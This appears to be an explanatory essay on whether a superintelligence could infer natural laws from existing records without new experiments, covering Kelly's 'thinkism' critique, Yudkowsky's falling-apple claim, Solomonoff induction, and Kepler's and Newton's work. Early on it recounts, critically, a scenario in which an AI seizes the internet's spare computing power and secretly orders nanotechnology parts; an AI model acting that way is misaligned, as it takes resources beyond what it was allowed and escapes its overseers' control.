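# How much a superintelligence could infer from existing data without new experiments

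## What is claimed and what stands in the way

A superintelligence is a reasoner far better than any human at every kind of thinking. No one in the debate supposes that it could break physical law or know about things that have left no trace within its reach. Since at least 2008, writers on artificial intelligence have argued about how much such a reasoner could learn from existing data alone, meaning everything that people and instruments have already recorded (text, images, measurements, databases). Some think that a good enough mind could work out the laws of nature and how human psychology works from those records. Others think that the records fit too many theories, are too noisy, or lack the one measurement that would settle the matter, so even a perfect reasoner would have to run experiments. The dispute affects forecasts of how quickly advanced AI could change science and medicine,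 because faster computers would speed up reasoning but would not shorten a trial that follows patients for five years.

### The charge of thinkism

Sceptics take the term "thinkism" from a 2008 essay of that name by Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired* magazine, on his blog, The Technium. Kelly uses it for the belief that thinking about a problem smartly enough is all it takes to solve it. *Thinkism* criticises a scenario from the website of the Singularity Institute, a group that studied and promoted the idea of smarter-than-human AI. In the scenario, an AI takes over the internet's spare computing power, solves protein folding for artificial proteins in a few hours, emails rush orders to peptide synthesis laboratories, and two days later receives the parts of a working nanotechnology by post. Kelly thought the story confused intelligence with work.

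His main example is ageing. He wrote that no amount of thought will discover how a cell ages or how it loses its telomeres (the caps on the ends of chromosomes, which shorten as cells divide), and that no intelligence could figure out the human body by reading and contemplating all the world's scientific literature. In his other example, the smartest physicists become a thousand times smarter, but without a collider "they will know nothing new" about subatomic particles.

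That last phrase overstates what the example shows. Old collision records might still contain a pattern that everyone has overlooked, and a new collider adds collisions at energies that no machine has yet reached. But the main complaint still holds, because if nobody has recorded what happens at those energies, a clever reader of the old records can only extrapolate. Transformer's 2026 article *Why AI won't cure cancer anytime soon* makes the same complaint about medicine, where researchers can't train a model on measurements that haven't been taken.

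Kelly also worries about time, because experiments on living things take days, months or years, and a cell's metabolism can't be rushed. *Think Twice* (2013), a long reply to Kelly on a blog about the future, separates the question of how much data a reasoner needs to reach a given conclusion from the question of whether experiments could run faster than they do now. It is optimistic on both counts and describes, for instance, a robotic system that tests 1,536 compounds at once, but it grants that finding out how metabolism works takes experiments. Only the question about data concerns inference from existing records, since faster experiments still produce new data.

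Kelly expected AI to speed up science, and he hoped the speedup would be significant. He also expected AI to ask questions that no human would ask.

### Thinking in place of testing

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that superintelligence would lead to human extinction. In an online supplement to the book, *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, they begin their reply to the objection by conceding that a civilisation of very fast minds would sometimes have to wait for results. They compare this to a three-hour shopping trip, with two hours on horseback and one in the shop. A car ten times as fast as the horse cuts the travel to twelve minutes, but the hour in the shop remains, so the whole trip is only two and a half times as fast.

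They then list six ways in which thought can replace tests or make them quicker or easier. A reasoner may realise that earlier observations already contain the answer. It may find a faster test that is about as reliable. It may run many quick, unreliable tests in parallel, or run several complicated tests at once and put its effort into untangling the results. It may build better laboratory tools, such as a single bacterium with the genes to make every drug it wants to try, so that it doesn't have to order each drug separately. And it may skip the tests by taking its ten best guesses and building a device that works whichever of them is true.

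Four of these six are ways to experiment faster or better, so they are a fair answer to Kelly's point about calendar time, but they still require experiments. The trick with ten guesses avoids the experiment, but it doesn't reveal which guess was right, and it fails if the truth is an eleventh. That leaves the idea that earlier observations may already contain the answer, which Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate with AI systems that learn to pilot robots, sometimes purely in simulation. Such simulators use mechanics that people established by measurement long ago. The example therefore supports reusing old experiments, which is valuable, though less so than discovering a new law.

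Their historical evidence is mixed in the same way. The Human Genome Project finished two years ahead of a fifteen-year schedule and $300 million under a $3 billion budget, and researchers mapped most of the genome in the final two years, with improved methods and equipment. But they did this by sequencing the genome faster, not by deducing it. Yudkowsky and Soares's comparison between software and space probes is more relevant. Programmers can test changes cheaply, so they try things and fix what breaks, while space probe engineers think much harder before launch because a trial is ruinously expensive. In ordinary human work, then, more thought can evidently replace some trials. How many it can replace is in dispute, and Yudkowsky and Soares claim only that existing data is *sometimes* enough, with Einstein as their chief example, and that the need for experiments is a weaker constraint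 than it looks.

### Three claims that often run together

People who defend inference from existing data may be defending any of these:

(a) A reasoner could find the laws of nature from a few seconds of raw video.

(b) All of humanity's records together suffice for laws and mechanisms that nobody has found.

(c) The records hold more than people have extracted from them.

Claim (a) goes back to Yudkowsky's short story *That Alien Message* (2008), where he writes that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would have general relativity among its hypotheses by the third frame. Kelly denies claim (b) when he writes about reading the whole literature. Yudkowsky and Soares hold claim (b) for some questions and leave open which ones.

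Claim (c) is much weaker and is compatible with Kelly's argument. *Think Twice* defends it by listing inventions that came long after people could have made them. The Egyptians, Greeks and Romans had what they needed for a hot-air balloon, but the first one on record flew in 1783. People had lenses for well over two thousand years before anyone saw a cell through a microscope. These examples are better evidence of human slowness than of what one can infer from records, because they are inventions, and the first balloon flight was itself a trial. *Do It Like Darwin*, a 2026 essay, gives an example closer to the claim. Charles Lyell had already argued that small changes over immense stretches of time shape the earth, and breeders had already turned wolves into chihuahuas and mastiffs. The theory of natural selection came from combining such ideas and observations, which required no new experiment.

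Readers of the essay objected that Darwin had collected a great deal of evidence himself on the voyage of the *Beagle*, including geological evidence. The essay's author replied that what matters is whether anyone *had* to collect it. That seems a fair answer, but another objection is harder to meet. Some other theory may have fitted the facts known in 1838 as well as natural selection did, or better, even though natural selection looks like the obvious reading in hindsight. Having the facts available may therefore not have been enough to single out the right theory.

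The claims also need to be judged separately. If (a) is false, (b) and (c) may still be true, since a few seconds of video is a tiny part of the record. Even if (a) is true, (b) does not follow for biology, because the basic laws of physics alone do not determine which enzymes a human liver contains. Finding a neglected result in old papers supports (c) but is little evidence about the other two. Eight cases test the claims one by one, from the apple through planetary records, medicine and weather to today's language models.

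### Old experiments and new ones

Observational data are records of events that no one arranged as a test, such as shop receipts, hospital files and photographs of the night sky. In an experiment, someone deliberately sets one condition, holds the others fixed or randomises them, and records the result. For example, a thousand people's notes on how much coffee they drink and how they sleep are observational data. Tossing a coin each evening to decide who gets coffee and who gets decaf would make this an experiment, which could separate the effect of coffee from the effects of coffee drinkers' other habits.

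The difference matters because some structures of cause and effect can be distinguished only by intervention. Raye's *Universal Limits on Intelligence* cites results by the computer scientist Judea Pearl showing that no amount of observational data alone is enough.

Existing data, though, include the results of millions of past experiments, so the superintelligence in this debate would have more than passive observations to learn from. Kelly's "scientific literature" consists largely of such results. Transformer points out that AlphaFold, the Google DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins, learned from structures that generations of biologists had measured in the laboratory. *Do It Like Darwin* relies on experimental results from one field to answer questions in another. The debate is therefore about whether *new* experiments are necessary, given all the old ones.

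### Counting evidence in bits

Both sides can use Bayes' rule to weigh evidence. The odds of a hypothesis after seeing the data equal its odds beforehand multiplied by how many times more likely the data are if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. The probability of a hypothesis before seeing the data is called its prior.

Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely hypotheses, exactly one of which is true. An observation that rules out half of them gives one bit of information. One bit leaves 500 hypotheses, two bits leave 250, and ten bits are enough to identify the true one, because ten halvings divide the number by 1,024. This calculation holds only if every bit helps distinguish between the hypotheses that remain.

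Real evidence usually favours a hypothesis without excluding its rivals, so more of it is needed to identify the true one. If the true hypothesis starts at odds of 1 to 999, ten bits of evidence multiply the odds by 1,024, which makes them about even. Being 99% sure takes about 17 bits. *How Much Evidence Does It Take?* (Yudkowsky, 2007) describes a lottery with 131,115,985 possible tickets and boxes that always beep for the winning ticket but also beep for one losing ticket in four. Each beep provides two bits of evidence. A losing ticket has only a one-in-a-million chance of passing ten boxes, but there are so many losing tickets that more than a hundred can be expected to pass. Using seventeen boxes reduces the chance of error to below 1%.

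Yudkowsky argues in *Einstein's Arrogance* that evidence is needed to find a theory as well as to confirm it. Picking out one candidate from a hundred million for serious attention takes about 27 bits of evidence, and this requirement applies to a hunch as it does to any other process in a brain.

These numbers are small compared with the millions of bits that an ordinary photograph takes up on a disk, and much of the optimistic view's appeal comes from this apparent surplus of data. But not every bit on a disk is a bit of evidence. The computational physicist who blogs as titotal points out that a 400-megapixel camera in a pitch-black room with its lens cap on captures hardly more information than a Game Boy camera would. *That Alien Message* itself states three limits: one more bit cannot be expected to remove more than half of the remaining probability, a repetitive message carries no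 more information than its compressed version, and a bit provides no information about a quantity it isn't correlated with.

Priors can also make data look more informative than they are. *Think Twice* reports a study in which half of the respondents recognised Napoleon in a portrait of six by seven pixels, about 168 bits, and suggests that scientific breakthroughs might likewise need less information than people assume. That may be true, but the respondents already knew what Napoleon looked like. The portrait only had to pick him out from the faces they knew, and ten well-chosen bits are enough to pick one face out of a thousand. Someone who had never seen or heard of him could not have learned who he was from those pixels.

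### Underdetermination, noise and missing variables

Underdetermination occurs when two or more theories fit the same data equally well. For example, a wet pavement in the morning fits both a night of rain and a street-cleaning lorry at dawn.

Noise is variation in the data that hides the quantity you want to measure. If your bathroom scale varies by a kilogram from one reading to the next, a single weighing cannot show that you lost a hundred grams.

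A missing variable is a quantity that matters to the answer but that nobody recorded. The essay *Inference Speed is Not Unbounded* gives the example of a man who says he has three siblings, the first male and the second female. No reasoner can tell the sex of the third from this.

Better thinking helps with noise, underdetermination and missing variables, to different degrees. It helps a good deal with noise when there are many readings, because averaging shrinks random errors and a clever analyst may also notice that the scale reads high on warm days and correct for it. Averaging can't remove an error that is always in the same direction. With underdetermination, a reasoner can search for a record on which the rival theories disagree, such as whether the rooftops were wet too. Failing that, it can prefer the simpler theory, but this relies on its prior and adds no evidence. A missing variable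 is the hardest problem, and solving it requires finding something in the records that correlates with the variable. For example, the man's Facebook photographs might well show the third sibling. If nothing on record correlates with the missing quantity, any mind can at most state the odds.

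## Three frames of a falling apple

The boldest of the three claims is that a few seconds of raw video would be enough to find the laws of nature. It comes from *That Alien Message*, a story Yudkowsky wrote as an argument. The story takes place on an Earth where the average IQ is 140 and one person in a thousand is a potential Einstein. One night a star changes its brightness by a factor of exactly 256. A second later another star does the same, then another, and the changes arrive at this steady pace only when seen from Earth. Some stars brighten and others dim, so people read the sequence as a binary message.

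### Grids of bits

The message is 4,194,304 bits long, about half a megabyte, and takes a month and a half to arrive. Analysts find patterns in it long before the end. The first 32 bits differ from the next 32 in only 7 places, where unrelated bits would differ in about 16. After 16,384 bits the message roughly repeats. These patterns suggest a grid with 512 cells per row and 32 bits per cell, in which neighbouring cells are similar, as in a picture. Each cell splits into four groups of eight bits, which people at first take for four colours. But cells resemble their neighbours in the same row more closely than those in the next row, which an ordinary flat picture would not explain.

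After years of work, two theories remain. One treats the grid as a projection of objects in a space with five dimensions, three of one kind and two of another. The other treats it as a cellular automaton, a grid whose cells change according to a fixed rule. Researchers show bright students only the first 32 rows and test how well the students' models predict the other 224, to guard against theories that merely fit what everyone has already seen.

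Ten years later a second grid arrives. It fits small movements of the objects in the five-dimensional space, and it looks nothing like what the leading automaton theories predict. Physicists now write equations for how the objects move. A third grid arrives after another ten years. It contains information about acceleration, which leads to a major revision. The fourth adds little, and the fifth looks almost exactly as everyone expects.

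Yudkowsky writes that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would have thought of general relativity by the third frame. It might favour Newton's mechanics, but general relativity would be "still a hypothesis under direct consideration". The superintelligence might guess the theory from a single frame if that frame showed a bent blade of grass. He argues that the laws of physics aren't very complicated and that the mathematics can be developed before the data is available, as Riemann worked out his geometries before Einstein used them. He thinks our own civilisation would also come up with the theory, given ten years for each frame.

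The physicists in the story succeed because its author lets them. Early readers also noticed that these physicists bring thousands of years of science to the grids. They can try out variations on a universe they already know well, which a machine that had seen only three frames could not do. Other readers replied that a real AI would have the internet as well as the webcam. That is probably true, but it replaces the claim about the apple with one about all of humanity's records.

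Yudkowsky accepts that there are limits on how much anyone can infer from a bit of data, but he thinks they lie far above anything humans achieve. He would bet, though not at extreme odds, that no superintelligence will come close to using its sensory data efficiently. He measures efficiency against an ideal method called Solomonoff induction.

### An ideal method of prediction

The mathematician Ray Solomonoff published the idea in 1964, and Leonid Levin later made it rigorous. It works like this:

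1. Write the observations as a string of bits, and choose a programming language that can express any computation.
2. Collect every program whose output begins with that string.
3. Give each program a weight of 2^(−length), where length is its number of bits. Each extra bit halves the weight.
4. To predict the next bit, compare the total weight of the programs that print 1 next with the total weight of those that print 0.
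5. When the bit arrives, drop the programs that got it wrong, and repeat.

The weight in step 3 is the chance that tosses of a fair coin would spell out the program. *Ultimate Intelligence Part I* (2015) uses a language in which no complete program is the beginning of another, so the weights add up to at most one.

Suppose that only three programs remain, with lengths of 10, 12 and 13 bits. The shortest predicts a 1 and the others predict a 0. Their weights are in the ratio 8 to 2 to 1, so the method gives the 1 a probability of 8/11, or about 73%. If the next bit is a 0, it rules out the shortest program, and the 12-bit program then has the most weight.

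Real data contain noise, so the mathematics also covers sources that fix only the probability of each next bit. Let K be the length in bits of the shortest program that computes those true probabilities. The error at each step is the squared difference between the true probability and the predicted one: if the true chance of a 1 is 0.9 and the prediction is 0.7, the error is 0.04. The central theorem puts a limit on the expected total of these errors, however long the data run:

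total expected squared error ≤ (ln 2 / 2) × K ≈ 0.35 × K

The proof uses the fact that the true source is one of the hypotheses in the mixture, with a weight of about 2^(−K). The mixture therefore never gives the data less than 2^(−K) times the probability the true source gives them. Sterkenburg (2026) proves the general version in *Solomonoff induction*. If you score predictions by the logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened, a mixture's total loss exceeds that of any of its members by at most a fixed number of bits, which depends only on that member's weight. Here the number is K. Switching from bits to natural logarithms introduces the ln 2. The remaining factor of one half arises because the squared error at any step is at most half the expected loss at that step.

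An enthusiast on the forum LessWrong guessed that general relativity would fit into less than a thousand bytes. If K is that size, or 8,000 bits, the limit on total squared error is about 2,770. A fifty-fifty prediction about a bit that was certain adds 0.25 to the total, so the method could make about 11,000 such predictions over all time. A single uncompressed frame from a 640 by 480 pixel webcam, at 24 bits a pixel, contains 7.4 million bits, so the average squared error over that frame would be below 0.0004 per bit. For sources with no randomness, Bauwens and Kuznetsov (2026), in *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification*, state a limit on the unsquared errors of K × ln 2, about 5,500 here, plus a constant. These limits help explain why people who know this theorem think three frames are plenty.

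### What the theorem leaves out

The 8,000 bits might cover the equations of gravity, but K is the length of a program for the video, and that program also has to specify a camera, a file format, a planet, a light source and an apple of a particular shape. Readers who argued about the apple on LessWrong called the extra part "bridge rules", because it connects the laws to the pixels. One of them thought it would be much longer than the laws. An optimist thought a megabyte might be enough.

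If the optimist is right, K is about 8 million bits and the limit rises to 2.8 million. Always predicting fifty-fifty gives a total error of at most 1.8 million over one frame, so for the first frame the theorem guarantees nothing better than that. Over three frames, the limit is about half the largest total error that fifty-fifty predictions could give. The method may do much better than its guarantee, but the theorem gives no reason to believe that it will. *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction* calls this limit the key justification for using the method on long sequences of low complexity, but three frames are a short sequence compared with the program needed to produce them.

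The guarantee weakens further if part of the data follows no computable law. The bits that do follow one still become easier to predict over time, but Bauwens and Kuznetsov show that for some patterns the total error on those bits grows without bound. They do bound the total squared error, but their bound grows exponentially with the length of the pattern's program, while the ordinary bound grows only in proportion to K.

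A program can also predict well without containing the true law. One that moves the apple with a constant downward acceleration can predict every pixel as well as one that solves Einstein's equations. If two programs output the same video, their relative weight never changes, and the theorem holds whichever has more. Only the prior, which depends on program length, separates them. The theorem doesn't show that nature favours short programs either. Sterkenburg points out that the proof of reliability needs only some positive weight for every hypothesis, and he finds it unclear what the preference for simplicity adds.

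A program's length depends on the programming language. General relativity, for example, would be short in a language with a built-in command for curved space. Any general language can run programs written in another through a translator, so the two languages disagree about a program's length by at most the length of the translator. *Realism about the external world* (2026) says the field usually treats the choice of language as largely insignificant because the theorems hold for all of them. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) says the existing literature finds the method highly dependent on the choice. Both descriptions are fair, because the translator's length stops mattering with endless data but can decide which theory is ahead when there are only three frames. A translator of 1,000 bits is enough to shift the relative weight of two theories by a factor of 2^1,000.

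Finally, no computer can carry out the method. Sterkenburg gives a simple version of an argument that the philosopher Hilary Putnam published in 1963. For any predictor that a computer can run, we can build a sequence by writing down, at each step, a bit that the predictor rated at 50% or less. The sequence is computable, because a program can produce it by running the predictor in a loop, but the predictor never learns it. Every real machine, including a superintelligence, therefore has some computable sequence that it never learns. A computer can approximate the ideal by running more programs for longer, but it can't determine how close it has come, and a later estimate may be worse than an earlier one.

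### The apple in numbers

A more direct way to judge the claim is to work out what the frames contain. Suppose the webcam takes 30 frames a second and each pixel covers 2 millimetres of the scene. Call the apple's height in the three frames y₁, y₂ and y₃. The change from one frame to the next gives its speed. The change in that change, y₃ − 2y₂ + y₁, is the second difference, and it gives the acceleration. Its size for a freely falling apple is the acceleration g times the square of the time between frames:

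9.81 m/s² × (1/30 s)² = 0.0109 m

That is about 1.1 centimetres, or 5.5 pixels. If each position has an independent error of half a pixel, the second difference has an error of 0.5 × √(1 + 4 + 1), or 1.2 pixels, so the analyst knows g to within roughly 20%. A superintelligence would measure more precisely by using the apple's whole outline. The outline of an apple 8 centimetres across passes through about 125 pixels, and averaging over all of them might reduce the error to about 2%.

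These percentages hold only if the analyst knows the scale and the frame rate, neither of which is recorded in the pixels. Falling objects accelerate about a sixth as much on the Moon as on Earth, so an apple dropped there and filmed at 12 frames a second would show the same second difference of 5.5 pixels.

Three positions also yield only one second difference, so they give a value for the acceleration but can't show that it is constant. That takes at least a fourth frame. If the analyst had thought every second difference from 0 to 20 pixels equally likely, a measurement of 5.5 with an error of 1.2 would provide about two bits of information, and the sharper measurement would provide five or six. Many of the 22 million bits in the frames help with shapes, colours and shadows, but very few concern the strength of gravity.

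General relativity would be even harder to infer from the frames. For an Earth of given mass and size, it predicts a surface acceleration about 7 parts in 10 billion stronger than Newton's law does. This changes the second difference by roughly 8 trillionths of a metre, or four billionths of a pixel. With errors of half a pixel, you would need to average about 10^17 such videos to reduce the error to the size of the effect. Even then, the average wouldn't distinguish the two theories, because a slightly heavier Earth under Newton's law would produce the same number.

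The apple's motion therefore doesn't change the odds between Newton's theory of gravity and Einstein's. If general relativity is plausible after the third frame, its mathematics already made it plausible before the first.

### Other reasons for an apple to fall

titotal treats Yudkowsky's passage as a claim about probabilities. On this reading, three frames of the apple would put Newton's law of gravity near the top of the list, and one frame of an apple with one of grass would make general relativity reasonably likely. titotal thinks both are wrong, while conceding more than he has to. He lets the machine work out the image format. He accepts that two frames could reveal solid objects in three dimensions, if the apple turns a little between them, because markings near its middle then shift further than those near its edge, and some disappear on one side while others appear on the opposite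 side. A third frame shows that motion needn't be uniform.

After that the gains shrink quickly. A few more frames make constant acceleration very probable, and further frames of the same apple mostly repeat what the earlier ones contain. This explains why early progress can mislead. The first picture rules out an immense number of possible worlds, so people may expect the next one to rule out as many.

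Constant downward acceleration also has many possible causes. The camera might be in a spaceship that is speeding up. The ground might push or pull equally on everything above it, or objects might carry some unseen property like electric charge. Perhaps things accelerate unless something stops them. Newton's explanation needs a body outside the picture that is some 25 orders of magnitude more massive than anything in it, and whose centre is millions of times further away. None of the other explanations needs such a body, so a preference for simplicity counts against Newton's.

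Even a reasoner who guessed that masses attract each other would not know how the pull depends on distance. It might weaken with the square of the distance, with the cube, or not at all. Over a drop of one metre near the ground, the inverse-square law changes the acceleration by about three parts in ten million, far too little for a webcam to detect. Some readers replied that an inverse-square law is natural in three-dimensional space, because an influence that spreads out evenly weakens with the square of the distance. That is a good reason to consider the law, but it isn't evidence that the pull varies with distance.

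titotal's most vivid example has two apples falling side by side. They accelerate downwards together and show no sign of approaching each other, so anyone who didn't know about the Earth would take them as evidence *against* attraction between masses. He supposes that each apple has a mass of 0.1 kilograms and that they are half a metre apart, and he puts the force between them at about 2 × 10^(−12) newtons. This is close to the right figure:

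6.67 × 10^(−11) × 0.1 × 0.1 / 0.5² ≈ 2.7 × 10^(−12) N

He then gives the acceleration as 2 × 10^(−12) metres per second squared, which is about ten times too small because he did not divide the force by the mass of 0.1 kilograms. The correct value is 2.7 × 10^(−11). In empty space, the apples would meet after about thirty hours, not the five days he gives. Each would move 1.3 nanometres in ten seconds, not about a tenth of a nanometre as he says.

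The webcam still could not detect the attraction between the apples. A movement of 1.3 nanometres is more than a million times smaller than a pixel covering 2 millimetres, and the gentle breeze in titotal's example pushes on an apple about seven billion times as hard as the other apple pulls. He adds that averaging over huge numbers of videos might not help, because two apples close together could alter the flow of air between them in a way that looks like attraction. He also observes that nobody measures the pull between masses by accident. To do it in the laboratory, Henry Cavendish needed a ball of about 160 kilograms, a specially built balance and a closed case to keep out draughts.

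The curve of the blade of grass depends on its weight, density and stiffness, and the stiffness comes from structures inside its cells that no webcam can record. A reasoner could build a simple model of strips bending under a downward force and get the shapes about right without learning what the force was.

titotal had also played a trick. The apple he showed his readers came from a computer-generated video and the grass from a project in the graphics program Blender, and neither used Newton's law or Einstein's. Whatever a superintelligence might infer from those two images, general relativity would have been the wrong account of how they came about. The trick shows that a picture can look right without the physics behind it. It says less about real photographs, which do come from a world with the full set of laws.

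### What can be said for the apple

Yudkowsky's defenders have made several replies. The easiest is that he only claimed a superintelligence would be considering general relativity as a hypothesis, possibly ranked below Newton's theory, while titotal set out to refute the claim that it could deduce the theory. This is a fair reading of Yudkowsky's sentence, and titotal himself mentions that a superintelligence might come up with the equations while playing with mathematics. But the weaker claim depends less on the apple, because a mind that can explore all of geometry could write down Einstein's equations without seeing anything. Having them on a list of candidates is useful once better data arrive, but it is not yet knowledge of the world.

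Another reply is that a real photograph shows far more than an apple falling. It has shadows that point to a light source, drops of water that bend light, reflections, and blurred colours at the edges that reveal something about the lens. One suggestion is that a superintelligence could infer the laws of electromagnetism from the behaviour of light, and then relativity from those laws. The picture's existence is also evidence, since most conceivable laws of physics would presumably never produce anyone who could build a camera.

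titotal's answer is that a webcam reduces light to three numbers per pixel, for red, green and blue. Even an analyst who somehow recovered the full spectrum would have to know what temperature is before the glow of a hot body meant anything. The route through light is more promising than the fall, but so far it is a sketch and not a derivation.

Other defenders argue that there are few short programs. One guessed that general relativity takes less than 10,000 bits of code and that hardly any other program that short would fit a video. Another added that a mind fluent in curved geometry might find Einstein's equations no longer than Newton's. Both may be right about the equations, but a rule of constant downward acceleration is shorter than either theory and fits the three frames equally well.

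In 2022 a LessWrong user ran a small test of the story. *Contest: An Alien Message* gave readers a binary file with no explanation and two weeks to find the process that had produced it. Working together, they found it in two days. Some readers recognised that the file was a list of 2,095 numbers in a standard 64-bit format, and others noticed that a number was often followed by its own negative. The winner saw that some numbers were half of earlier ones and worked out the rest of the rule. The rule starts with 1.3, 2.1 and −0.5 and moves along the list. If either of the next two numbers has an absolute value above 2, it appends half of the first. Otherwise it appends their product plus one, and then their difference, subtracted in both orders. The winner's short program reproduced the file exactly.

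This is evidence that people can recover a hidden rule from raw bits without any experiment, but the conditions were favorable. The file used an encoding familiar from ordinary computers, which disappointed one reader, and the numbers were the rule's complete output, with no noise and no camera in between. A follow-up puzzle, *challenge a much more alien message*, also asked for a short program, and its setter expected nobody to find it.

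## Laws of motion from records of the planets

The planets circle the Sun at many distances, whereas an apple falling past a webcam shows gravity at only one distance from one body. Astronomers recorded the planets' positions for centuries before anyone could explain them. These records are purely observational, since nobody could experiment on the planets. Kepler's laws and Newton's law of gravity came largely from these records, which makes this the best historical case of learning laws from existing data.

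### From directions to an ellipse

Tycho Brahe, a Danish nobleman, spent some twenty years measuring the positions of the planets. He had no telescope, but his large instruments kept most errors to about two arcminutes, or a thirtieth of a degree. His assistant Johannes Kepler inherited the records in 1601. According to *Machine learning and serving of discrete field theories* (2019), Kepler took five years to find his first two laws, and Isaac Newton explained them 78 years later.

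Tycho's records give the directions of the planets but not their distances, which Kepler worked out from the directions. Mars takes 687 days to go round the Sun, so two sightings 687 days apart show it at the same point in its orbit. Earth is in a different place on the second date, and the two lines of sight cross at Mars. Kepler first used sightings of Mars at the same point to plot Earth's orbit, then used Earth's positions to plot the orbit of Mars.

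Kepler began with circles, as everyone did. One of his best circular models still missed some of Tycho's positions by eight arcminutes, about a quarter of the Moon's apparent width. Kepler knew that Tycho's errors were smaller than that, so he rejected the model. If he had relied on Ptolemy's ancient observations, which were accurate to about ten arcminutes, noise would have hidden the misfit. He tried an egg-shaped orbit before he settled on an ellipse. The ellipse of Mars is only 0.4% narrower than it is long.

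Kepler also believed that the Sun drove the planets, so he measured their motion from the Sun, whereas Copernicus had measured it from the centre of Earth's orbit. Kepler's first law is that each planet moves in an ellipse with the Sun at one focus. His second is that the line from the Sun to a planet sweeps out equal areas in equal times. His third, which he published in 1619, is that the square of a planet's period is proportional to the cube of its average distance from the Sun. Jupiter, for example, is 5.20 times as far from the Sun as Earth is and takes 11.86 years to go round. The cube of 5.20 is 140.6, and the square of 11.86 is 140.7.

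Kepler's third law can be inferred from very little data once someone has worked out the planets' distances. *TensorFlow Enabled Genetic Programming* (2017) describes it as a classic test for learning algorithms and uses a table of nine planets with two numbers each, which summarise many nights of observation.

### From the third law to the inverse square

For circular orbits, Newton's inverse-square law follows from the third law in three lines. Let r be the radius of the orbit and T the period:

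speed: v = 2πr / T

acceleration towards the Sun: a = v² / r = 4π²r / T²

with the third law, T² = k × r³: a = 4π² / (k × r²)

The constant k is the same for every planet, so a planet twice as far from the Sun accelerates a quarter as much. Newton showed that an elliptical orbit with the Sun at one focus also requires an inverse-square force, and that the law of equal areas means the force points toward the Sun.

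But Tycho's tables contain no measurements of force. To get from accelerations to forces, Newton needed his laws of motion, which rested partly on experiments such as Galileo's with balls rolling down ramps. He also needed a reason to think that the pull on the planets was the same thing as weight, and he found one in the Moon's motion. The Moon is about 60 times as far from Earth's centre as an apple in a tree is, so an inverse-square pull should be 3,600 times weaker there. An apple accelerates at 9.81 metres per second squared, and dividing by 3,600 gives 0.0027. The Moon's distance and its period of 27.3 days give the same acceleration.

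### Neptune and Vulcan

Predictions from Newton's law later failed twice in similar ways. By the 1840s Uranus, discovered in 1781, had strayed about two arcminutes from its predicted path. The French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier assumed that Newton was right and that an unseen planet was pulling on Uranus. He calculated where that planet should be, and on 23 September 1846 Johann Galle in Berlin found Neptune within a degree of that position.

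Le Verrier used Uranus's deviations from its predicted orbit to work out Neptune's direction accurately, but the planet he predicted was about twice as heavy as Neptune and a fifth further from the Sun. The deviations did not determine the distance well because a heavier planet further out pulls on Uranus in nearly the same way as a lighter one closer in.

The point of Mercury's orbit closest to the Sun moves slowly round, mostly because the other planets pull on it. In 1859 Le Verrier reported that it moves 38 arcseconds a century more than those pulls explain, and Simon Newcomb later corrected the excess to 43. (An arcsecond is 1/3600 of a degree.) Le Verrier again proposed unseen matter, this time inside Mercury's orbit. When a village doctor reported a black dot crossing the Sun, Le Verrier accepted it as a planet and named it Vulcan. Astronomers looked for Vulcan for decades, often during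 eclipses, but it does not exist. General relativity accounts for the 43 arcseconds.

So the same scientist reasoned the same way from the same kind of discrepancy, and was right once and wrong once. The physicist Pierre Duhem explained in 1906 why this can happen, and the philosopher W. V. Quine later extended the point to knowledge in general. A theory yields predictions only when combined with other assumptions. To predict where Mercury will be, you need the law of gravity, the laws of motion, a complete list of the bodies that matter, their masses, the shape of the Sun, and some trust in the telescope. If the prediction fails, you can conclude only that at least one of these is wrong.

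Astronomers proposed changes to several of them. Some suggested a flattened Sun or a ring of small bodies. In 1894 Asaph Hall suggested changing the law itself, so that gravity weakened with distance to the power 2.00000016 instead of 2. If the power is 2 + δ, an orbit turns by about πδ radians on each circuit. Mercury makes 415 circuits a century, so Hall's δ gives

415 × π × 0.00000016 = 0.00021 radians, or 43 arcseconds.

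This fits perfectly, and it should, because Hall chose δ to make it fit.

The usual reply to Duhem and Quine is that simplicity and further data narrow the choice. Further data helped rule out Hall's law, which would also turn the Moon's orbit by about 140 extra arcseconds a century. By 1903, Ernest Brown's work on the Moon's motion had excluded that much extra turning. Such data can also come from old records. Observers at Jérôme Lalande's observatory in Paris had logged Neptune as a star on two nights in May 1795 and attributed the difference between the two positions to error. A reasoner with the old catalogues might have confirmed Le Verrier's prediction without new observations.

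Simplicity was a less reliable guide to explaining the anomaly in Mercury's orbit. In 1859 the simplest explanation was an extra planet, because it left Newton's very successful law of gravity unchanged and the same approach had led to the discovery of Neptune thirteen years earlier. A reasoner who weighed the known theories by simplicity would presumably have chosen the extra planet, Vulcan, as Le Verrier did. The correct theory, general relativity, had not yet been proposed, so it wasn't among the theories to be weighed. A superintelligence might well have thought of it, and that would be its advantage over Le Verrier.

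### Formulas found by machine

Computers now search for laws by symbolic regression, which looks for a formula that fits a table of numbers. A program builds formulas from variables, constants and operations such as division, and ranks short, accurate ones highest. The number of possibilities grows very quickly with length. Ten symbols can form ten trillion different strings thirteen symbols long. To narrow the search, some programs fit coefficients to a fixed list of terms, while others mutate and recombine their best formulas. AI Feynman, a program that Silviu-Marian Udrescu and Max Tegmark introduced in 2020, uses a neural network to look for symmetries that break the problem into smaller ones.

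Khoo, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Celestial Machine Learning*, gave AI Feynman a table for Mars from Kepler's *Rudolphine Tables* of 1627. It lists the planet's distance from the Sun at 180 angles. With the bare angles as input, AI Feynman produced polynomials and other curves, none of them an ellipse. When the researchers supplied the sine and cosine of each angle instead, three of the nine formulas had the right form. Banning exponentials and logarithms didn't help by itself, but in combination with the sines and cosines it removed the main rivals to the ellipse. The best simple formula was

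r = 1 / (0.6624 − 0.0613 cos θ),

where r is the distance and θ the angle. This is an ellipse with an eccentricity of 0.0925, close to the modern value of 0.0934.

Kepler calculated the table's entries from his ellipse, so the table contains much more theory than Khoo and colleagues recognise. They treat it as a compilation of Tycho's sightings that assumes only a central Sun and a flat orbit. One column gives a second angle, E, measured at the ellipse's centre, and the distance should be 1.5235 × (1 + 0.09265 cos E). At 60 degrees the formula gives 1.59408, and the table has 1.59407. AI Feynman therefore recovered an ellipse from numbers that Kepler had made with one, which is a fair test of its search but leaves out the hard part of Kepler's work.

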